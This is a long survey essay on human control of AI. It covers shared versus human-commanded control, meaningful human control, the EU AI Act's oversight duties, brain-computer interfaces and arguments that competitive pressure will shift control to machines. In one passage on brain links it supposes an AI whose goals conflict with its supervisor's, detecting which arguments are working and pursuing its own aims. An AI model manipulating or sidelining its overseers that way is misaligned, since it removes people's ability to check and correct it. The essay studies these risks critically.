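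In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue for shared control by examining how supervision fails. A supervisor plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Tsamados and colleagues identify four weaknesses. Supervisors lose track of the situation. A small change in the surroundings can upset a division of tasks that designers fixed in advance. People come to trust a system too much after it has worked well for a long time. Supervision also tends to focus on technical performance and neglect legal and social risks. When a supervisor fails, organisations may automate more of the work, which gives the next supervisor even less practice.

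Tsamados and colleagues think the arrangement is especially unsuited to foundation models, which are AI models trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. People direct these models through frequent instructions in ordinary language, and their providers keep updating them, so planning, programming and supervising no longer happen in separate stages. They conclude that control is better understood as something people and machines produce together.

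This is a good description of how people work with a chatbot, but it depends on a broad definition of control. Tsamados and colleagues say that human operators have control when their decisions and actions ensure that a system performs well, safely, ethically and lawfully. Suppose a hospital machine checked its own work so well that its operator rarely needed to refuse anything, and the hospital then removed the option to refuse. Results might be as good as before, but an advocate of human command would say the operator had lost control.

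Abbass (2019), in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to partly reconcile the two views by separating how people and machines divide tasks, who divides them, and who may authorise the division. He describes software agents that monitor both partners, including the human's heart rate and brain activity, and reassign tasks according to how far each can be trusted. If an attacker takes over the machine, the agent gives some of its tasks to the human. If someone else seems to have taken the human's place, the agent gives some of that person's tasks to the machine. A hospital could let such an agent reassign scans overnight under rules authorised by a senior doctor. The doctor on duty and the machine would then share control of individual scans, but a human would command the overall arrangement. The doctor on duty might still object if the agent mistook them for an intruder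 and gave some of their scans to the machine.

### Meaningful human control

If the person in command can be elsewhere, or can have made the relevant decision months earlier, it is no longer obvious what counts as human control. The same problem arose over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition.

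Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the idea of meaningful human control a philosophical foundation. They first argue that a person can be in the loop without having control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, has too little information and too few options to control anything. Drawing on theories of moral responsibility, they propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

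Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test is how it would respond if circumstances were different. A weapon system, for example, would have to detect whether children were present at a target, and change course if the facts gave the commander a reason to call off the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies. It worked well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

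Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when something goes wrong. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

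Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander might use a weapon for an unlawful attack because they know it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon would then be under meaningful human control, and the commander would be guilty.

A 2016 crash shows how the conditions apply to driver assistance. A Tesla driver died while using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's full attention. The system had misidentified a large white truck ahead as part of the sky. The driver had an overwhelming reason to stop, and the car did not respond to it, so tracking failed on this occasion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a sufficient response over a range of circumstances, with a threshold set for each use, so one crash doesn't prove that the system failed the condition in general. Judging that would require knowing how the car handled trucks of other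 colours and in other light. The driver also counts as part of the system, so an attentive driver could have made up for the camera's error by braking.

Tracing is harder to assess. Perhaps the engineers understood the limits of the software but assumed that drivers would supervise it, while the driver accepted the duty to supervise but overestimated the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers and military commanders, and conclude that in such cases nobody satisfies the condition, because no single person has both kinds of understanding. Whether this happened in 2016 depends on what the engineers and the driver knew. Shneiderman gives some reason to look beyond the driver, arguing that the name "Autopilot" suggested more than the system could do and that its designers had allowed drivers to ignore warnings to watch the road.

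Flemisch and colleagues place Autopilot in an "unsafe valley" between level 2, where the driver must supervise all the time, and level 3, where the driver must take over on request. A car in this valley does enough of the driving to let the driver relax, even though relaxing is unsafe. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues note that a person in this position can remain technically in the loop, and legally liable, without being able to control the system effectively. They want controllers to have practical skill and to know how the system works, which would require changes to driver training. Engineers can also change the road, for example by adding a separate lane to keep cyclists away from cars that cannot deal with them safely.

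### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. (Cars largely fall outside it, because the EU has separate rules for approving vehicles.) Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

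- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output although other available evidence shows it to be wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work.

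These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, and the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

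The list comes close to requiring that the machine be observable, predictable and directable, but only by the human. In that sense Article 14 favours human command. Outside biometric identification, though, it requires only that a person be able to overrule the machine, not that anyone approve each decision. A bank could comply even if its staff accepted nearly every recommendation, as long as they had a real opportunity to reject them.

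### Responsibility without power

A formal right to overrule a machine can leave a person worse off than having no role at all. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a collision to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator may have had little control over the failure.

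One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water. They did make mistakes, but their instruments could not show them what they most needed to know. Cases like this establish that people can be blamed for more than they controlled, but not how often this happens.

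Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, worry more about the institution than the operator. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to the practice of mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe without showing that the human improves anything. They argue that the word "loop" encourages this because it has two meanings. Being kept in the loop by a colleague means receiving information, usually without being expected to act, while in a robot's control loop, instructions flow back and change what the robot does. A bank can therefore say an employee is in the loop when the employee is only kept informed, and let customers assume that the employee can change what the system does.

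The bank may benefit legally from doing so. EU data-protection law grants some rights only over decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank's customers may lose protection once an employee takes part, however slightly. Elish's operator takes too much blame, whereas Wilson and colleagues are concerned with cases where the institution avoids accountability and perhaps nobody answers for the harm. Their argument rests on the language of oversight and on earlier research, and they have not yet done the studies of real workplaces they propose.

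A nominal role is also so common for a practical reason. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that people often have to decide without a complete picture of the situation. Getting one would take a long time, and the organisation installed the machine to save that time.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a reply to Elish. Tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame after one. In their example, a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that the equipment will allow them to do their job, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the pilot did this but an engineer or inspector failed, responsibility goes back to whoever failed. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone would therefore not meet the tracing condition.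 This is a sound answer to the charge that the theory creates scapegoats, but it won't stop a court or a newspaper from blaming the operator.

In a more practical reply, Shneiderman wants designers to treat "human mistakes" as design failures. He also wants machines to keep detailed records, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, for independent bodies to review. Good records could show what the operator was able to see and do at the time.

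Advocates of shared control can answer that operators who share control have real influence and better information, so they are less likely to be blamed for something they could not affect. But sharing control also makes it harder to tell who did what. If the car and the driver both turned the wheel, investigators have to separate the two contributions, and a court can punish only the driver of the two.

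On humanwashing, Wilson and colleagues ask what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything. They do not conclude that people should leave the decision to machines. A hospital could answer much of what they ask by recording how often its radiologists overrule the model and how often they are right to do so. Xu and colleagues suggest putting the computer in the human's loop, but that would not satisfy Wilson and colleagues, because the phrase still leaves out what the person does.

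### What either view requires of the human

Human command improves decisions only if people know when to overrule the machine. In the earlier example, the model reads 88 of 100 scans correctly and the radiologist reads 80 correctly, including 5 of the 12 that the model gets wrong. If every scan calls for a yes or a no, they disagree on 18 scans, and the radiologist is right on only 5 of those. A radiologist who overruled the model every time they disagreed would lower the total from 88 to 80. One who overruled it on only 8 scans, including the right 5, would raise the total to 90. A radiologist who is less accurate overall can therefore still improve the result, but only by being right more than half the time when overruling the model. Someone who values human command for accountability may accept a lower score, but will still want the radiologist to understand the case well enough to answer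 for the decision.

Shared control relies less on the person's judgement, because the machine can also correct the person, but it requires more coordination. Both must keep track of who is doing what at every moment. A driver who doesn't realise the car has just stopped steering is in more danger than one who never had any help. The machine also needs accurate information about the driver, since a car that misclassifies a glance at the mirror as inattention may intervene at the wrong time.

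Under either arrangement, the person needs a source of knowledge besides the machine's output, enough practice to use it, and enough time to act. They also need to be free to disagree. If a manager makes a loan officer explain every override in writing, but requires no explanation for accepting the computer's recommendations, the officer will soon stop overriding them, even if the software allows it.

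## The case for coupling mind and machine closely

A person with full authority over a machine can still be too slow to use it. An engineer may have the right to veto any change a program makes to a power grid, but can't review each change if the program makes a thousand a second. Some people blame the slow connection between humans and computers. People have to speak or type their thoughts, while computers exchange data almost instantly, so they argue that a faster link should let people keep a share of the thinking and the control. Licklider imagined his symbiosis with the person seated at a console, but others now want to connect the computer directly to the brain.

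### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces. His argument for them is based on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries each second. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. According to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he told an audience in Dubai in 2017 that people process about 10 bits a second and computers a trillion. He said that a fast interface to the brain would help people and computers work together, and that it "maybe solves the control problem".

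At a Neuralink presentation covered by Verdict, Musk said that even benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast interface would let them "go along for the ride". In remarks reported by Fortune (2024), he said that without such an interface, an AI would find dealing with people "like talking to a tree". That year, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he forecast that interfaces would reach 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

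The inventor Ray Kurzweil wants a merger for a different reason. He thinks it would let people have thoughts that nobody can have now. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots will connect the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, to computers in the cloud. This would add artificial layers to the neocortex, which he compares to its growth in our ancestors that made language and art possible. The machines would be part of people, so people would not need to keep up with them. This requires far more than a fast connection, because the artificial layers would have to work with the natural ones as a single mind, and nobody has built anything like this.

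### How an implant reads an intention

After a spinal injury, a person can still intend to move, but the command no longer reaches the muscles. An implant picks up the command in the brain. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* explains that a surgical robot places the Neuralink device's threads of electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The electrodes record spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. A program called a decoder learns which patterns of spikes go with which attempted movements, then uses new patterns to move a cursor. Speech implants decode attempts to speak into text or a synthetic voice.

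The recorded patterns drift over time, so users have to recalibrate the decoder. In a post of 2 October 2026, quoted by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, Neuralink said it had trained a model on over 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity. Calibration time fell from 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week for some users. The company also claimed a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits a second. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) gives the previous record as 10.39.

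In a common test of this kind, the user clicks on whichever square in a grid the computer highlights. A correct click among roughly a thousand squares counts as 10 bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. On such a grid, the record would mean slightly more than one correct click a second. Neuralink says this beats most able-bodied people, but nobody has checked the comparison independently. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's average for an able-bodied person with a mouse as 8 to 10 bits a second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study of a different interface, found 4.8 to 6.4 for the mouse. The same device's score can therefore seem equal to a mouse's or twice as high, depending on which mouse figure is used, and Łysoń warns against comparing results from different laboratories.

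Neuralink reports that participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. An earlier trial by another group decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, according to Zheng and Meister's 2024 review, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Paradromics, a rival manufacturer, advertises more than 200 bits a second, but that benchmark measures the information the device collects, not how fast a person expresses anything.

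Neuralink counted 21 trial participants in January 2026. *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (Basenor, 2026) cites a June post on X that gave the number as 26, but the company does not appear to have confirmed it. Musk had forecast a thousand by 2026. The implant remains experimental, and the people who use it have severe disabilities, so the trials provide little evidence of what a healthy person would gain.

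One participant in the speech trial has used the implant to phone his wife and to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has published no detailed figures on the speed, accuracy or reliability of these functions. This use of the implant is the closest so far to the partnership Musk describes, although the implant takes the place of a keyboard.

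### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, arrive at the same figure for people as Musk did in Dubai. Musk attributes the slowness to the fingers, but Zheng and Meister think the mind is just as slow.

Their method is to count only the differences that matter to a task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it leaves the text unchanged. For other tasks, they take the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possible answers and divide by the time:

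| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 seconds | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

The Rubik's cube contest is the best evidence against Musk's view that slow hands are the problem, because competitors finish looking at the cube before they start to solve it. They spend about as much time looking as turning. If he were right, looking should take far less time than turning.

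At 10 bits a second, the typist would produce 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, in eight hours without a break. That is about 57,600 words of English, compressed as far as the language's predictability allows. A link carrying a million bits a second would transmit it in less than a third of a second.

The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's own list goes as high as 50, for recognising objects. It gives 13 for following spoken English and 39 for speech across 17 languages, so much depends on how one counts the information in language. But even 50 bits a second is only 180 kilobytes a day, and Musk's forecast would still be 20,000 times what a person could fill.

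Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist interviewed by The New York Times (2024), objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and supervising an AI is a conscious task.

Angle wrote *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* on behalf of Paradromics, so he has an interest in the answer. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, sampled 10 times a second. This counts the positions a body could take rather than those a person chooses between. He argues more convincingly that fast interfaces matter for experience. Suppose a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and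 into the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision takes only one bit, but a player who just said "left" to a robot would miss the experience of playing. Fast interfaces may therefore be worth having for people who want to move and feel again, even if they never make anyone think faster.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) identifies the gap in the evidence that most helps Musk's case. All the measurements come from people acting through their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that an implant might one day reach. Jiang regards this as an open empirical question. The cube evidence suggests that no such stream is available for solving a cube, but that task is unlike forming a plan or choosing a goal.

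The 2018 review *Information Theory and Cognition* points out that information theory deals with the whole set of messages someone might send, while thinking is about a particular message. "Yes" is at most one bit whether the question is about lunch or about shutting down a reactor. So people's bit rate, whether low or high, does not prove how much they contribute.

### Steering a language model without an implant

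If people can send only a few bits a second, they might benefit from choosing those bits carefully. In 2023, NicholasKees and janus proposed "cyborgism", in which a person works so closely with a language model that the two think almost as one. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the idea from the same year, describes the aim as exploiting the models' general intelligence while people keep control.

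NicholasKees and janus had in mind models that continue whatever text they receive. The user generates several continuations, picks one, edits it, and goes back to try another branch when the text goes wrong. The person supplies the goal and the judgement, and the model supplies knowledge and many ideas. NicholasKees and janus wanted researchers to use this method to make AI safer, without first building AI agents that pursue goals by themselves.

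Suppose the model offers eight continuations of 100 words each. Choosing one takes 3 bits, while the chosen text contains about 500 bits by the typist's measure. The person supplies less than 1 per cent of the information but may still have decided where the argument goes, as Ashby's man did when he picked a plumber and left his secretary to find the number. Reading all 800 words takes over three minutes at 250 words a minute, and an implant that registered the choice instantly would hardly shorten that.

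Critics doubt that the user alone controls the direction of the work. If all eight continuations share a mistaken assumption, choosing the best of them will not remove it. The user has to notice the mistake and write something else, which gets harder after weeks of reading the model's prose. NicholasKees and janus also conceded that their tools might speed up AI research in general, including dangerous research. Much of their evidence is janus's own account of working this way, which makes the method credible as a practice but can't show that it produces better research than ordinary chatbot use.

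### From a faster link to control

Suppose the radiologist takes five minutes to examine a scan and two seconds to click on "tumour" or "no tumour". Removing the click would save less than 1 per cent of the time, because nearly all of it goes into understanding the scan. Sending answers faster does not give the human a larger part in the reasoning. For example, Grok works out how to carry out the speech participant's orders, and it would still do so if they arrived ten times faster.

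Control may need very little bandwidth anyway. One bit can stop a machine, if the person knows when to send it and the machine obeys. People can also slow the machine down. Zheng and Meister mention tournaments of the computer game StarCraft that limited programs playing against people to a rate of actions people can sustain. An organisation could likewise make an AI wait for its supervisor, though its competitors might not do the same.

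Jiang adds that a brain signal is not yet something the person has said, since a word may be active in the brain because someone is about to speak it, is reading it silently, or has decided not to say it. The user has to select and authorise the word before it counts as theirs, and this takes time however many electrodes there are. Neuralink's speech participant used to start and stop the decoder with a physical button. A new function detects the intention to speak from brain activity alone, which helps people who are losing the use of their muscles. But pressing the button also confirmed that the participant meant to speak, and the program now has to infer this.

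Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes interfaces that can write information into the brain as well as read from it. Doctors already do this in limited ways, such as stimulating the brain electrically to treat Parkinson's disease. Jiang cites an experiment in which artificial touch improved a person's control of a robotic arm. Neuralink's planned vision implant would stimulate the visual cortex, but the company has not yet placed one in a human.

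None of these devices changes a person's opinions. The merger that Musk and Kurzweil hope for would go much further, because the machine would have to contribute to the person's thinking. A supervisor who experienced an AI's conclusions as their own hunches would have trouble doubting them, and their agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the AI was right. Even through an interface that only reads brain activity, an AI could detect which arguments were working before the person had made up their mind. If the AI's goals conflicted with the person's, a closer link would give it more ways to achieve its own. Musk's case is therefore stronger for benign AI, where the danger is being left behind, than for the control problem he thought it might solve.

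### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that brain-computer interfaces would make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery brings risks such as infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes. Healthy people can get most of the benefits from devices outside the head, and they can already search the internet with their eyes and fingers.

Neuralink says that its device has caused no serious adverse events in participants. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the manufacturer and covers few people. Some of the implant's threads retracted from the brain of the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, within weeks, which bore out Bostrom's worry about electrodes. Engineers restored his control of the cursor by changing the software. A person with paralysis may reasonably accept such a risk, but it would not be worth taking just to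 answer email faster.

Bostrom's deeper objection is that getting data into the brain faster would not by itself make a person think faster. The eye already sends the brain millions of bits a second, and much of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. Thinking faster would also require faster machinery for understanding, which would mean replacing or upgrading nearly the whole brain. Anyone who could build that machinery would already have human-level AI and would not need to implant it.

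Kurzweil could reply that joining the machinery to a brain matters a great deal, because it might make that person more capable, whereas an AI in a data centre might simply outperform them. This answers the charge that the surgery would be pointless, but only if the result is still the same person and the original brain keeps some influence over what that person thinks and does. If artificial layers eventually did nearly all the thinking, the biological part might have no more control over them than the hospital's last radiologist has over the model.

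A more modest reply relies on the brain's ability to learn. Infants learn to interpret signals from their eyes and ears, so an adult with a permanent implant might learn to use a new stream of data without anyone first decoding how that person's brain represents information. Bostrom anticipated this reply and asked why the same data should not be shown to the eye as a pattern or played to the ear as sound, since the brain could learn from those too. Angle thinks implants might eventually do better by supplying signals at a later stage of processing, where less data could produce an equally rich experience, but he presents this as a direction for research. For now, there is no good reason to give healthy people an implant instead, though there is an obvious one for people who are blind or who can neither speak nor type.

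## The case that control will pass to machines

Human command, shared control and brain interfaces all assume that people can choose how much of a decision to keep for themselves. Some writers doubt that this choice will last. They think people will give up control because keeping it costs too much, even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Several authors have contributed parts of the argument, which has five premises:

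1. Machines get better at a task faster than people do.
2. Once a machine is better at the task than the person checking it, the human step costs time and accuracy.
3. Firms and states that drop the human step outcompete those that keep it.
4. Authority follows the work, so people who no longer do a task eventually stop making the decisions about it.
5. People find it hard to take back what they have handed over.

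The conclusion depends on all five claims. For example, a firm may gain nothing by dropping human checks if they keep catching errors that the machine misses. And if people could easily take back control, handing over too much would only be a temporary mistake.

### Machines too fast to interrupt

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always step in and change a machine's course because it can do only what they put into it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may not understand what it is doing until it has finished, when criticism is useless. In the same way, a driver may see a wall and brake too late to avoid hitting it.

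Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest such programs gave fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed earlier games and changed the weights to match those that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the person who had written it.

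Wiener argued that a programmer's ability to switch a machine off is useless if the programmer doesn't know when to do it. He compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because the body no longer senses its own position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could stop the machines at any time but might go bankrupt making bottles that wouldn't sell before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

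The bottle machines are not intelligent, so a supervisor can lose control to a machine just because it is fast. Wiener's warning is therefore hard to dismiss, but it applies only to processes that do lasting harm before anyone notices. His remedy was for people to make quite sure that a machine's purpose is the one they really want before they start a machine that nobody can interrupt.

He expected the brain to remain better at some level of thinking "for a long time at least", though that level might keep rising. It has risen quickly in recent years. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve their scores.

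Advocates of co-evolution would dispute the premise that machines improve faster, because people learn too. But each person has to learn separately. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a human expert needs years of training and cannot be copied, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power.

### What a human step costs

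In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AI would be safer as a "tool". Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would make the same calculation and then act on the result. The two differ only in this last step, so programmers could usually have the machine stop after displaying its result. The hospital's diagnostic model is a tool in this sense.

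The essayist Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that users would not settle for tools, because an agent gives them what they actually want. People want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a means to that. Gwern also argued that the person who approves each action holds the machine back, and more so as the machine improves. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If the person takes a share h of the original time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

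1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h.

Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a decision on a loan and an officer takes one minute to check it. Removing the officer would save 10 per cent of the time. If the program becomes 100 times faster, it needs only 5.4 seconds, and the whole process takes 65.4 seconds, about a ninth of the original time. The officer's check still takes one minute but now accounts for 92 per cent of the total, and the bank could decide 12 times faster without it.

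According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code. Hiring more reviewers lets a company check more code at once, but each check takes as long as before. Whether that delay matters depends on the business. Someone who waits a week for a mortgage won't notice an extra minute, but a minute is far too long in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

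Gwern illustrates the loss of accuracy with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were mostly choosing among moves that the program suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess suits the argument unusually well because the rules never change and the program needs no information from outside the board. A radiologist, by contrast, can add outside information, such as that a patient worked with asbestos.

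Gwern also thinks agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. He offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose only to give advice, so it can do whatever the tool does, and it can also act when acting helps. As he notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also leaves out whether the agent's owner can trust it to only give advice. However, much of what language models can do comes from training them to predict text people had already written, which requires no action in the world.

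Many longer tasks do not yet fit the premise that human steps reduce accuracy. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed without human help. The figure is self-reported and covers one generation of agents, so it is a reason to keep people involved now but little evidence of how long they will be needed.

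### Whether dropping the human step wins

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to face intense pressure to let AI systems make decisions about investment, supplies and the use of resources. A firm that required strict human oversight might become uncompetitive. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills that they expected machines to take over. A hospital that expected a model to read all its scans in ten years would train fewer radiologists now, and so would need the model sooner.

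AI companies respond to the same pressure. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, argues that companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause AI development across several companies and countries, with checks that everyone is complying. It argues that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead. Anthropic is itself a competitor stating the competitive premise, and it also has an interest in saying that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

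Armies compete too. Gwern wrote that the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. He also saw signs that operational pressure was turning the pilots' approval into a formality. He later added that by 2019 the Pentagon, which had promised to keep a human in the loop, was discussing weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

But dropping the human step can also ruin a firm. In 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned and ran up enormous losses before the staff could stop it, and outside investors had to rescue the firm within days. Gwern takes this as a sign of how few people a trading firm can keep in the loop and still be profitable.

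Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this point more generally in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business, so the market should reward firms that keep control. This challenges the premise that firms that drop the human step win. The argument is strongest where mistakes are frequent and the firm pays for them, and weaker where mistakes are rare, appear years later or harm somebody else.

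Liability can make a firm pay for human checks. Suppose a check costs a bank £2 per decision and catches one serious error in every 1,000 decisions. If each error would cost the bank £1,000, the check saves an average of £1 per decision, so the bank gains £1 per decision by dropping it. If the courts made the bank pay £5,000 for each error, the check would save £5 per decision and the bank would keep it. This only works while the person doing the check catches errors.

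Lawmakers can require a human check, as the EU does when police use AI to identify a face from a distance. A law requiring every bank to keep such a check, for example, would stop banks from dropping it to get ahead of their rivals. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of AI agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain. Firms can use their profits to change the rules, as Kulveit and colleagues say the tobacco industry did for decades. The problem is harder between states, because no government can make a rival's army keep a human in the loop.

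The history of steam boilers supports both sides of this dispute. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) recall in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that boilers were still exploding frequently in the early 1900s, and that industrialists in the age of steam claimed that rapid innovation made rules obsolete. Governments and insurers eventually made boilers much safer. This is a reason for optimism about regulation, but only where a society can survive its early mistakes and correct them.

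### Whether authority follows the work

A firm could let machines do all the work and still decide what work they should do. Control would pass to the machines only if they came to make those decisions too. Wiener thought they would. He wrote that slave owners wanted a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

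The comparison between the philosopher and a machine is weaker than it looks, because the philosopher had aims of his own and a machine might have none. But a master who depended on the philosopher's advice could lose control even if the advice was honest. If the master could not judge the advice and had always done well by following it, he would keep following it.

Krinkin and colleagues warn that in the close partnership they recommend, the machine's role could grow until it becomes the "defining dominant". People would first hand over calculations they cannot do themselves. They might then lose control of particular decisions, and later of the strategic goals and the prohibitions the machine has to respect. Krinkin and colleagues compare the partners to a captain and a helmsman, and think that even giving the machine an equal say in final decisions could put human control at risk. People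 have to give the algorithms more autonomy to get more out of them, yet they also have to remain unconditionally in charge.

This warning about where a design might lead comes without evidence that any system has gone that far. But Krinkin and Shichkina's plan to pass a tired person's tasks to the machine suggests how control could shift without anybody intending it. If the machine keeps improving, fewer and fewer of those tasks will return to the person after they have rested.

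The example of the captain and the helmsman also suggests a reply, because the captain decides where the ship goes even though the helmsman does all the steering. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI, as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running and monitoring machines. If they are right, people will keep their authority after handing over the work, so the fourth premise is false.

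People who control AI could end up relying on its own account of its work, like a captain who asks the helmsman whether all is well instead of taking bearings to check the course. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how the demand for speed can reduce people to passive approvers, while the loss of practice leaves them less able to intervene when a system fails.

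Even if humans keep control of machines, very few people might hold that control. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the extreme case, each employee would direct machines doing the work of 1,000 people. Most of the people who now do that work would have no say in it, though humans would still formally be in command.

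### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think an easily overlooked reason matters more, which is that these systems have always needed people to function and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If machines could replace people throughout a society, that need would disappear. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system carried out its instructions faithfully.

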